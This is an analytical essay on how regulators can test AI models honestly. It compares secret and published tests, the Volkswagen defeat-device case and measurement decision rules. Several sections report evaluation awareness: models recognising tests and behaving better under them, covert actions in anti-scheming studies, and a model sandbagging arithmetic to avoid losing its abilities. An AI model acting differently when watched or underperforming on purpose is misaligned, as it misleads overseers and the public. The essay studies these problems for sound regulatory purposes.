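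Attempts to obtain the documents have produced little. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September, as it describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It soon received 132 pages, but the government had blacked out nearly everything of substance, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement reached in September. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

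Outsiders may also have lost a source of comparison. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests frontier models, used to publish some of its findings. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from US Senator Budd's office cites reports that the administration told the center to stop.

### Blind tests at NIST and reserve powers in Europe

NIST's new testing programme, described in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), keeps much less secret. A data provider, such as a research laboratory, submits an original dataset, which others cannot access, and a task to perform on it. A developer submits a model, and NIST runs it on the data in its own closed environment without showing the developer the data. NIST then publishes the model's name, the dataset, the task, the metric, the score and a measure of uncertainty.

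AITE started in July with results from one model on three image-analysis tasks, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. The tasks come from quantum science, genomics and public safety. AITE is not a safety test, and the road map mentions no pass mark. NIST hopes to expand to hundreds of tests and to handle sensitive but unclassified data, which would bring the programme closer to what a safety regulator needs.

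A hidden test set can also become less reliable without anyone leaking a question. If a developer can submit many versions of a model, one may pass by luck, just as a developer that repeats a test can report only its best result. The regulator therefore has to limit the number of submissions, count all of them, or draw new questions each time.

Unlike the NSA under the order, the European Commission can compel access to a model. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has requested from the developer is not enough to check compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. It can demand access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests. Its request must state the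 legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

The Commission has no standing test or threshold of its own. Article 92 works more like a power to inspect. The Commission could, for instance, repeat a developer's own test with a different judge prompt or ten times the attempts. This would make the second view considerably stronger, because the Commission might expose a developer that chose a protocol that produced favorable results. But other developers can learn little from this power about where the limit is.

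### Secret questions, secret protocols and secret thresholds

A regulator can keep the test questions, the rest of the protocol or the threshold secret, and each protects against something different. AITE hides only the questions, whereas the NSA's process apparently hides all three.

| Kept secret | What it prevents | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | training a model on the exact questions | tuning a model to a known judge or known attacks |
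| Protocol | tuning to the judge, harness or attacks, and exposure of the agency's own techniques | errors that outsiders could have found |
| Threshold | aiming just below the line | training for the test |

None of them prevents evaluation awareness, where a model notices that someone is testing it and behaves differently.

Keeping the questions secret has the fewest drawbacks, because the regulator can still publish what kinds of request it uses, how many there are and how it scores the answers. But secrecy makes bad questions harder for outsiders to find. Chouldechova and colleagues could identify the weak requests in a public test set only because they could read them. A regulator can reduce this problem by letting outside reviewers see a sample under a confidentiality agreement, and by publishing questions once it has replaced them.

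Keeping the protocol secret does much more harm, because outsiders then can't tell what a score means. A hacking test may not need a judge, since a program can often check whether the model got into the target system, but the score still depends on the token budget, as the UK AI Security Institute found on its own cyber range. A model could be covered at one budget and not at another, and with a secret protocol outsiders couldn't tell which budget the NSA used or whether the choice was reasonable. The NSA could disclose the budget, the number of attempts and the aggregation rule without revealing any exploits.

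Secrecy about the threshold is the hardest to justify. A secret threshold makes it harder for a developer to weaken a model just enough to avoid review. But a developer that had the test questions could lower the model's score as far as it liked, whatever the threshold was.

The secret also leaks with use, because developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. Imagine that scores run from 0 to 100 and a developer can submit versions of any strength. If it halves the remaining range with each answer, seven answers locate the threshold to within a point, because

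100/2⁷ ≈ 0.8.

Real developers would learn more slowly, since they do not know their exact scores on the secret test. Still, a company that submits several models a year will learn far more than a newcomer. This adds to an existing complaint from smaller laboratories. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that much of the industry does not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners, while the companies invited to the White House have at least seen the framework.

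### Aiming at an unknown limit

Critics also object that a firm cannot comply with a limit it doesn't know. How much this matters depends on what the limit measures. The NSA's threshold concerns capability, and nobody expects a developer to make its model worse at finding software flaws to stay below it. The developer mainly needs to know whether to plan for a review. A secret limit on safeguard failures would be a much bigger problem, because a developer has to decide how many harmless requests to block to stop harmful ones. If it doesn't know whether the limit allows attackers to succeed in 1 per cent of scenarios or 10 per cent, it will probably block too much or find out too late that it has blocked too little.

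De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some tests should be classified but wants developers to be able to tell, before training ends, whether they will face a review. Export controls offer a precedent. For decades, the US government has published thresholds, such as the key length of encryption products, while keeping its assessment methods secret. An AI regulator could similarly publish a rough screen based on training compute or broad capabilities, then use classified tests on the models that the screen flags.

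### Who checks the examiner

When everything is secret, the regulator, rather than the developer, can choose a protocol after seeing the results. An agency that wanted to review one company's model and spare another's could look at both scores and then set the threshold between them. Even an honest agency could adjust a test until it gave the expected answer.

The third view suggests a remedy, which is for the agency to fix its rule before it sees the scores. It can prove that it did so without revealing the rule. Before testing, it would publish

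h = H(D, r),

where D is the document containing the protocol and threshold, r is a long random string, and H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The random string stops outsiders from finding the threshold by trying every plausible number. A court or congressional committee with the right clearance could later receive D and r, recompute the fingerprint and confirm that nobody had changed the rule. This would show only that the agency had kept to its rule, and the rule might still be a bad one.

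The Federation of American Scientists proposes catching bad rules by bringing in assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure facilities and cybersecurity experience, and their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services based on outside assessments. The Federation acknowledges that this would take more time and money.

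These centres would be independent of the developers, but less clearly so of the government. Under the proposal, the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would choose them. The NSA also sponsors one of the suggested assessors, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The centres could still catch technical mistakes, which is the federation's main concern, but they might hesitate to accuse their sponsor of favouritism. It would help if two centres tested the same models separately and reported their disagreements to Congress as well as to the NSA.

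De Mooy would add protections for the developer, who would get a written explanation of the decision, with narrow redactions for national security, and could appeal to a different authority. The government would also publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. An appeal can correct a mistake about one model, and the yearly figures could help people spot wider problems, such as reviews that regularly overrun. Neither requires the government to publish any test questions.

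A further weakness is that the regulator may lack the capacity to run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), criticised a separate proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI under which developers could release a model if the tests weren't finished in time. The strength of such a check depends on the tester's staff and tools. The executive order has a similar problem, because it limits access to 30 days and relies on existing funds. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that the review may be too short to identify risks, and that storing sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers.

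De Mooy proposes that a developer should be free to release its model when the deadline passes, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. This protects companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency would let dangerous models through by default. If the government wants to make the final decision on a model, it has to pay for enough testers to finish in time.

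## Whether a known test can be kept honest

The first and third views depend on a test that developers know in advance, so developers can design for the test rather than for safety. Supporters of the fifth view would keep the test secret. Those who prefer a published test reply that regulators can keep it reliable by checking products in ordinary use and punishing cheats. Vehicle regulators have worked on this problem for decades. They failed badly with diesel cars and then did much better, though so far only for some emissions.

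### Why a car can do better in the laboratory

Laboratory and road results differ partly because manufacturers can lawfully take advantage of loose test conditions. The old European test, the NEDC, left room for variation in temperature and vehicle weight, so manufacturers could choose favourable values. A tighter procedure prevents them from doing so.

Manufacturers can also tune a car to the test cycle. Because the NEDC was gentle, engineers could make an engine cleanest at the speeds and loads in the cycle and accept worse results elsewhere. Such a car would produce much the same emissions if driven in the same pattern on a flat road in similar weather, because it doesn't react to being in a laboratory. The remedy is a test that covers more of the ways people drive.

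A defeat device is a design element that weakens a car's emission controls in normal use but leaves them working in the official test. A better driving cycle is not enough to stop this, because software can recognise the new cycle too. Regulators need a legal ban and some way to find out what the car emits in normal use.

### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

A study with a different purpose led to the discovery of the best-known defeat device. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could meet strict NOx limits, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers. It therefore looked for European diesels sold in the United States, where the limits were tighter. West Virginia University won the contract for the study, worth about $69,000 according to the team's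 slides (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues drove three cars on five routes in California with a portable measuring instrument on board. A California state laboratory also tested two of the cars on rollers. The table gives average NOx in grams per kilometre, for which the legal limit was 0.043.

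| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, official US cycle | 0.022 | 0.016 | not tested |
| Motorway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| Los Angeles streets | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Mountain road | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| San Diego streets | 1.480 | 0.675 | not tested |
| San Francisco streets | not tested | 0.815 | 0.053 |

Cars A and B were comfortably within the limit in the laboratory, but on the road car A exceeded it by a factor of 15 to 35 and car B by a factor of 5 to 20. On the mountain road, car A emitted nearly 70 times as much per kilometre as in the laboratory.

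The team could rule out several innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code. The engines were warm when the road tests began, which should have lowered emissions. The researchers also ran the portable instrument beside the laboratory's equipment while car B was on the rollers, and the NOx readings agreed to within about 10 per cent, so the instrument could not account for a difference of this size. Car C, which stayed near or below the limit except in the mountains, showed that a diesel could be fairly clean on the road.

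Thompson and colleagues suggested technical causes, such as a catalyst that was too small, and did not accuse anyone of cheating. They limited their conclusions to the three cars. The report did not name the makes, but the university later identified the two dirty cars as Volkswagens in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

The report went to the ICCT in May 2014. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December, and its engineers admitted to the California regulator on 3 September 2015 that the cars contained a defeat device. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the company disclosed a second engine calibration intended to run only during certification tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation on 18 September. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen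 Violations* puts emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the standard. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues reconstructed the mechanism from the software of the engine computer, which Bosch supplied. A function named "acoustic condition" put the car in test mode at almost every start. It required the oil, fuel and coolant to be between −50 and 140 °C and the air pressure to be at least 795 hectopascals, which is normal up to about 2,000 metres above sea level. The software then looked for evidence that the car was not in a test.

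From 2007 that evidence included the relation between time and distance. An official cycle prescribes the speed at each second, so after t seconds a car in the test must have covered a distance d within a narrow range. The software stored pairs of curves for these ranges, and a pair remained a possible match as long as

d_lower(t) ≤ d ≤ d_upper(t)

had held since the start. Later versions had seven pairs, several of which closely matched known official cycles. Once the car had strayed outside all seven, the software switched to normal mode, in which it could recirculate less exhaust gas through the engine. Recirculation lowers NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the particle filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 of the 120,000 miles that the law required.

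The software could safely mistake an ordinary trip for a test, since the car would only run cleaner than necessary for a while, but mistaking a test for an ordinary trip would have exposed the scheme. Contag and colleagues examined 926 versions of the software and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them, spanning eight years.

They also found a much simpler device in the Fiat 500X. It reduced how often the car purged its NOx trap once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds. The European laboratory test took less than 20 minutes, so it ended before the reduction began. Fiat Chrysler had stated that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test. That may have been literally true, because the device measured only how long the engine had been running.

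### What the law calls a defeat device

American law starts with a broader category, the auxiliary emission control device, which is any element of design that senses temperature, speed or "any other parameter" to activate, modulate, delay or deactivate part of the emission controls. It becomes a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective under conditions reasonably expected in normal use. ICCT (2016) compares the texts and notes that European law combines the two steps into one definition, in nearly identical language.

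Both the European and American rules allow exceptions for starting the engine, for conditions that the official test substantially includes, and for protecting against damage or accidents. In Europe, the last exception applies only if the device is also needed to operate the vehicle safely. The American rules also include an exception for emergency vehicles.

Neither definition mentions deception. The words "for the purpose of" describe what the element does to the emission controls, so a regulator needn't prove that anyone wanted to fool a test. General Motors' Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995 are an example. Contag and colleagues report that the cars ran on a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, which fixed a stalling problem but raised carbon monoxide above the limit. Official tests at the time were run with the air conditioning off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine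 and had to recall the cars.

On 17 December 2020, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on software that recognised the approval test. According to the court's German press release, *Ein Hersteller darf keine Abschalteinrichtung einbauen* (2020), a manufacturer may not install a device that systematically improves emission control during approval tests in order to obtain approval, even if the device also helps to prevent wear or clogging in the engine. A later order by the same court in a parallel case confirms that such a device remains illegal even if the improvement occasionally appears in normal driving.

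The 2022 case was harder because the software did not check whether the van was being tested. Volkswagen had installed it as a repair after the scandal, in a van that an Austrian firm had bought in 2011. After the update, exhaust recirculation worked fully only at outside temperatures between 15 and 33 °C and at altitudes below 1,000 metres. The German approval authority had accepted this. The seller argued that the full effect extended down to 10 °C, close to Germany's yearly average of 10.4 °C, and that all makers of comparable diesels used such a temperature window.

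In *GSMB Invest* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the window was a defeat device. It ruled that "normal use" means real driving as it usually occurs in the EU, including on cold days and mountain roads. The exception for engine protection covers only devices that guard against an immediate risk of damage or accident that creates a specific hazard during driving. The manufacturer must also have had no other technical solution available when the vehicle was approved, and high cost does not justify the device. A device that operates for most of the year under normal conditions cannot qualify for the exception.

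Under this ruling, the ban covers some tuning to the test. The temperature window comfortably included the NEDC's test temperatures, and the court treated controls that work only in such a window much like controls that work only in the test. The ruling may also affect existing approvals. According to Agence Europe, the court ruled in November 2022 that environmental organisations can challenge the approval of cars with defeat devices.

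### The gap in CO₂

The ICCT has compared official CO₂ figures with emissions in real driving since 2012. Most of the gap between them has nothing to do with defeat devices, so it is a useful measure of how much loose test conditions and tuning can lower official figures. Under the NEDC, real emissions exceeded the official figures by about 4 per cent for cars registered in 2001 and about 37 per cent for those registered in 2016, although the test's driving cycle did not change over that period.

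The replacement test, the WLTP, brought the gap down to about 8 per cent in 2018, according to fuel use that German drivers reported on a website. The gap has since begun to grow again. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), the tenth report in the series, uses better data, from fuel meters that new cars have had to carry since 2021. In data from some 8 million cars, the gap for combustion-engine cars and ordinary hybrids rose from 18 per cent for those registered in 2021 to 19 per cent for those registered in 2023. Drivers' own reports gave a lower gap of 11 to 12 per cent for the same years, with a similar upward trend.

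Plug-in hybrids are far worse. Their gap rose from 265 to 401 per cent, so a car with an official figure of 30 grams per kilometre would emit about 150 at the average gap. The main reason is an assumption in the official calculation about how much of the distance people drive on electricity. If owners rarely charge the battery, the official figure will be wrong even if the engine performs exactly as it did in the laboratory. Plug-in hybrids made up 9 per cent of new cars in Europe in 2025, according to electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026).

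A legislator could allow for a constant gap between official and real emissions when setting the limit, but a growing gap makes progress look faster than it is. Between 2018 and 2023 the official average for new cars fell by 28 per cent, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by only 15 per cent. Among cars with an exhaust, the official figure fell by 16 per cent and the real one by 1 per cent.

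### Road tests, spot checks and monitors in the car

For NOx, the EU responded by adding a test on public roads. While officials were preparing the change, ICCT (2014) compiled measurements from 15 modern diesel cars over 97 trips and 6,400 kilometres, and found that average NOx emissions were about seven times the Euro 6 limit. Since September 2017, new types of car have also had to pass a Real Driving Emissions (RDE) test, which uses portable equipment to measure emissions over 90 to 120 minutes of city, country and motorway driving. The rules limit the range of temperature, altitude and driving style but do not prescribe the speed at each second. The emissions limit includes an allowance for equipment error.

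National authorities also have to test cars that people have already been driving, so a manufacturer gains less by specially preparing a test car. A European Commission report explains that the authorities must check the official laboratory values for CO₂ on such cars. In the United States, if the EPA investigates a design as a possible defeat device, the manufacturer has to show that the design doesn't unnecessarily weaken the emission controls in normal use, according to the text of the rules reproduced by J. J. Keller.

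There is good evidence that this worked for NOx. Roadside sensors in several European cities have recorded much lower NOx emissions from diesel cars approved under RDE than from earlier Euro 6 diesels. Catalysts improved in the same period, but manufacturers had a much stronger reason to fit good ones, and keep them working, once cars had to pass the road test. As a rough comparison, cars have no CO₂ limit to meet on the road, and the gap between their test and road CO₂ emissions is still growing.

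A road test cannot cover everything, though, and comparisons with laboratory results are open to dispute. When West Virginia University later tested two Fiat Chrysler diesels on the road, the company questioned which results were comparable with those from the EPA's laboratory procedures, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. That question is fair for any road test, because hills, traffic and cold weather also raise emissions in cars without defeat devices. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) therefore proposed a seven-step vehicle testing method for finding suspicious calibrations without access to the software.

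Euro 7, which has applied to new car models since 29 November 2026, goes further. It requires an on-board monitor that can detect when exhaust emissions exceed the limits and report this outside the car. Separately, cars must send their fuel-use data to the manufacturer wirelessly, so the data should arrive sooner and more often. The rules are a week old, so nobody can yet know how well they work. Because the manufacturer supplies the monitor, regulators will need to check it against independent instruments, as the West Virginia team did with its own equipment.

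### Training on the questions and picking the best version

AI developers can also fit a product to a test, sometimes without meaning to. If test questions end up in the training data, a model may score well because it has seen the answers. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues wrote new problems to match a popular mathematics test in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were better at reproducing the old questions tended to have larger drops.

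The same check works for safety tests. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2 per cent of 1,000 published requests and to 6 per cent of 1,000 new ones that experts consider equally difficult. The difference is 4 points, with a 95 per cent margin of about 1.7 points either way if the errors are independent, so chance is a poor explanation. The check doesn't show whether anyone deliberately trained on the published requests, but a regulator doesn't need to know that if it relies on the score from the new ones.

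Selective reporting of scores is harder to see from outside. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Some companies could test many versions in private and publish only the score they liked. The paper identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. It estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open models together had received less than a third. A company with this data can train its models for the kinds of questions that voters ask.

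Testing several versions privately and releasing the one with the highest score inflates that score, even if every version is equally good. If a rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest-rated of 27 equal versions will be rated about 20 points too high on average. Fresh votes after release would gradually remove this error, but they would not correct for training the model to suit the voters' tastes. A legal test is usually not repeated after release.

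The version of Llama 4 that ranked near the top of the Arena in April 2025 was an experimental one, optimised for conversation, and differed from the model that people could download. The nearest equivalent in the car industry is sending a specially built car to the laboratory, so type-approval law requires the cars on sale to match the approved type. An AI rule can require a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested model, its system prompt and its filters, and let the regulator check it against the product on sale.

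The remedies for the other two problems are new questions and a count of every submission, as with a hidden test set. The regulator can still publish the rest of the protocol.

### Models that can tell a test from ordinary use

Evaluation awareness is a different problem, because a developer can follow every rule and still have a model that behaves differently under test, without anyone writing code to detect the test as Volkswagen did. Language models learn from text that includes papers and discussions about AI tests. Further training rewards good behaviour in artificial scenarios that resemble tests, so a model may learn to behave well mainly in similar situations.

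Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can recognise tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to estimate how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen example of real use 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for a human baseline and 50 per cent for guessing. Both models and humans did better on transcripts of an AI agent at work than on chats.

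A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted or act on it. System cards provide some evidence on both points. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an automated auditor in September 2025, the model said it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of the transcripts. Anthropic's researchers then suppressed internal activity connected with that suspicion. Some of these interventions made the model misbehave more often, which suggests that the suspicion had been improving its results.

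In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), working at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be under evaluation, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

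By February 2026 the problem had affected an outside evaluation. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think the results would provide much evidence either way. Apollo gave no formal assessment.

Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figures are better evidence that the effect exists than of its current size. Counting remarks about tests is also becoming a weaker measure, because it depends on monitoring the model's reasoning, which became harder with GPT-6 Astra. A model that never mentions a test may not have recognised it, or may have recognised it without writing that down.

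A simple model shows how much this could matter to a legal limit. Let a be the share of test cases in which the model treats the situation as a test, and b the same share in ordinary use. Let r₁ be its harmful rate when it does so and r₀ its harmful rate when it does not. If the cases are otherwise alike, the test understates the harmful rate in ordinary use by

(a − b)(r₀ − r₁).

With a at 50 per cent, b at 2 per cent, r₁ at 1 per cent and r₀ at 5 per cent, the rate is 3 per cent in the test and 4.9 per cent in ordinary use. The model would meet a 4 per cent limit in the test but exceed it in ordinary use. The two rates would be the same if the model were equally likely to treat either setting as a test. Mistaking ordinary use for a test is harmless in this respect, as it was with Volkswagen's software.

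A model that recognizes it is being tested can also distort a capability test by doing worse on purpose. In 2024 Apollo found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more wrong answers in arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead to the removal of its abilities. A model that did the same on a test of dangerous skills could score below the regulatory threshold despite having those skills.

### Trying the vehicle definition on AI

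Lawmakers who wanted to ban defeat devices in AI could start from the European definition and replace "emission control system" with "safeguards". The adapted definition would fit some of the cases much better than others.

| Case | Does something sense the test? | Are safeguards weaker in normal use? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software turns on extra filters during official tests | yes | yes | defeat device |
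| Training on the published requests | only if the model reacts to familiar text | yes, if the training doesn't carry over | arguable |
| Reporting the best of many versions | no | no, but the score is too high | not covered |
| Testing a special version | no | possibly | not covered, but the product differs from the one tested |
| Evaluation awareness that nobody designed | yes, in effect | only a comparison can show it | unclear |

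The 2022 ruling makes it arguable that training a model on published test requests creates a defeat device. Safeguards that block the exact wording of a public test but fail on ordinary paraphrases resemble exhaust controls that work only between 15 and 33 °C. A developer could answer that the model senses only the request, which every safeguard must do. But the European definition of a defeat device covers "any other parameter", and a legitimate engine computer also has to measure temperature.

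Evaluation awareness fits the sensing part of the definition well. The cues might be an implausible story, a fictional company name or a scenario that is too convenient, and the model's reaction could weaken its safeguards in real use. The phrase "element of design" is harder to apply. The Court of Justice reads it broadly, to include mechanical parts and the electronics that control them, but engineers had built those deliberately. If a habit emerged in training and nobody wanted it, a court would have to decide whether choosing the training process makes the result part of the design. The words "for the purpose of" create the same problem, because an accidental habit has no obvious purpose.

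An AI rule should therefore separate what it bans from how it measures safeguards. It could prohibit developers from building or knowingly keeping anything that makes safeguards work better in tests than in reasonably expected use. It could also require them to look for unintended differences, report them and base the official score on the worse setting. Proof of intent would affect the penalty but not the score. A developer that searched in good faith and missed a difference doesn't deserve a fine as large as Volkswagen's, but the public still needs the corrected score.

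The court's treatment of exceptions would apply quite well to AI. A developer might run an expensive filter in the official test and turn it off for most customers to save money or time. Under the 2022 reasoning, cost would not justify this. Switching off a faulty filter for an hour because it was blocking emergency calls might qualify as an exception, since the hazard would be immediate and specific.

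### What would settle the question

The West Virginia study was persuasive because the researchers used the same car and the same instrument on the rollers and on the road. Testers can run a similar matched comparison for AI by keeping the model, the safeguards, the requests, the judge and the aggregation rule fixed, and changing only whether the situation looks like a test. If the harmful rate stays the same across many kinds of request, the known test is probably measuring real behavior. If the rate rises when the signs of a test are removed, the official score needs correcting or the test needs replacing.

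The comparison is difficult because the tester cannot be sure of having removed every sign of a test. One approach starts from real use. In *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI described taking past conversations with identifying details removed, discarding the last reply and having a new model write it. The requests therefore come from ordinary use. This works less well for agents, because a replayed conversation can't respond to a new action as a real computer system would. The method also needs users' permission or strong privacy protection, and an outside evaluator needs the developer's cooperation.

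Another approach is to change the model's internal activity, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. They first trained a model to behave differently when it saw a sign of a test, so they knew which behavior the method should restore. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it behave as it did in deployment, even with the sign present. This is encouraging, but behavior that researchers trained into a model may be easier to suppress than behavior that arose on its own. The intervention may also damage the model in other ways, so testers should compare its effects with those of random changes of the same strength.

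Rare failures make all these comparisons expensive. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a harmful rate of 0.5 per cent in the test from 1 per cent in ordinary use, at the usual level of confidence, a tester needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.005 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 0.99)/0.005² ≈ 4,700

independent cases in each setting. A developer with millions of daily conversations can find that many, but a regulator without access to them cannot. This is the best argument for an AI counterpart to Euro 7's monitors: a legal duty to measure a random sample of real use with the official judge, under independent audit, and to compare the result with the score from before release.

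For cars, a known test became reasonably reliable once regulators also measured on the road and could penalise manufacturers for differences between the two results. The same combination should work against developers who train on the test questions or submit a version that scored well by luck. It might even work against evaluation awareness, since a difference in behaviour does harm only if it appears in real use. But measurements in real use come after release, which is too late if a single failure could do grave harm. Until matched comparisons can show before release that a model behaves the same way in tests and in real use, a good score on a test that the model can recognise is weak evidence about the gravest risks.

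## Who bears the uncertainty near the limit

Even an honestly run test can produce a score too close to the limit to show whether the model meets it. If a model scores 4.6 per cent against a limit of 5 per cent, its true rate may be on either side, and the decision rule determines who bears the risk of a mistake. A legislature that writes one test into law will probably compare the score directly with the limit. The EU code requires a safety margin but lets the developer choose its size. People who want to test against the strongest realistic attack would usually treat uncertainty as a reason to fail the model.

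### Three decision rules from metrology

Inspectors face the same problem with weighing scales and waste water, so metrology, the science of measurement, has standard rules for it. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), also known as JCGM 106, describes three decision rules. Under simple acceptance, an item passes if its measured value is within the limit L. Under guarded acceptance, it passes only if the value is below L by some margin w. Under guarded rejection, it fails only if the value is above L by such a margin.

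The guide calls the chance of a false pass the consumer's risk, because the user often bears the consequences, and the chance of a false fail the producer's risk. The table applies the three rules to a 5 per cent limit on harmful answers and a test of 400 independent requests. The margin is 1.645 standard errors, which corresponds to a one-sided 95 per cent bound.

| Decision rule | Highest passing score | Harmful answers allowed in 400 | Model with a true rate of 3% fails | Model with a true rate of 7% passes |
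|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | L | 20 | 1% | 7% |
| Guarded acceptance | L − w | 13 | 32% | 0.1% |
| Guarded rejection | L + w | 28 | almost never | 55% |

Simple acceptance is also called "shared risk", since an error may harm either the developer or the public. For a score right at the limit, the chance of a wrong decision is about 50 per cent. Guarded acceptance protects the public well but fails about a third of the models whose true rate is 3 per cent. Guarded rejection protects developers instead, and passes more than half of the models whose true rate is 7 per cent.

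Police use guarded rejection for speeding. In the guide's example, a radar has a standard uncertainty of 2 per cent, and the officer wants to be 99.9 per cent sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h. The officer should then issue a ticket only from a reading of

100/(1 − 0.02 × 3.09) ≈ 107 km/h.

The driver gets the benefit of the doubt because the state has to prove the offence. A manufacturer has to prove that its own parts meet a specification, and the relevant standard, ISO 14253-1, makes guarded acceptance the default.

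A rule for AI models may need both approaches. A developer that asks to release a potentially dangerous model resembles the manufacturer, and a regulator that wants to fine a developer for exceeding the limit resembles the police. With the same 5 per cent limit and 400 requests, the law could allow release at 13 harmful answers or fewer and a fine only at 29 or more. For scores in between, ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) offers the labels "conditional pass" and "conditional fail". A regulator could respond to either result by running a larger test.

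Guidelines from ILAC, the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories, explain what the laboratory standard ISO/IEC 17025 requires. If a customer wants a pass-or-fail verdict as well as a measurement, the laboratory must agree a decision rule with the customer, unless the specification already contains one. It must document the rule, consider the risk of false passes and false fails, and state the rule in its report. ILAC expects them to agree the rule before the measurement, because the same result can pass with one margin and fail with another. The standard does not prescribe a particular rule.

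The choice between guarded acceptance and guarded rejection also affects how carefully people test. Under guarded acceptance, a smaller test is harder to pass because its margin is wider. With 100 requests instead of 400, the highest passing score falls from 3.25 to 2 per cent. Under guarded rejection, it rises from 7 to 9 per cent, so a developer would gain from a less precise test. The World Anti-Doping Agency, which also uses guarded rejection, avoids this problem by basing the margin on a maximum acceptable uncertainty instead of each laboratory's own uncertainty.

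Simple acceptance needs a similar safeguard. Inspectors verifying measuring instruments have compared results directly with the limit only if the expanded uncertainty, roughly two standard errors, was at most a third of the permitted error. For a 5 per cent limit on harmful answers, meeting that condition would take about 680 requests, even if chance were the only source of error.

How often this uncertainty matters depends on how many products are near the limit. OIML points out that inspectors have few chances to make mistakes when a production process rarely makes borderline items. AI developers may produce many borderline models, because safeguards cost money and annoy users, and a developer that knows the test can stop improving its safeguards once its model just passes.

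### Was Europe's conformity factor an error allowance or a weaker limit?

When the EU added its road test for cars, its choice of decision rule led to years of litigation. The Commission set the road limit by multiplying the Euro 6 limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre by a "conformity factor". The factor was 2.1 at first, which gave 168 milligrams, and was due to fall to 1.5, which gave 120.

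*Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) gives different reasons for the two steps. The first step, a factor of 2.1, was meant to let manufacturers "gradually adapt". The second was meant to require full compliance with the limit of 80, with a margin allowed for the additional uncertainty of portable instruments. The European Commission had to review that margin every year.

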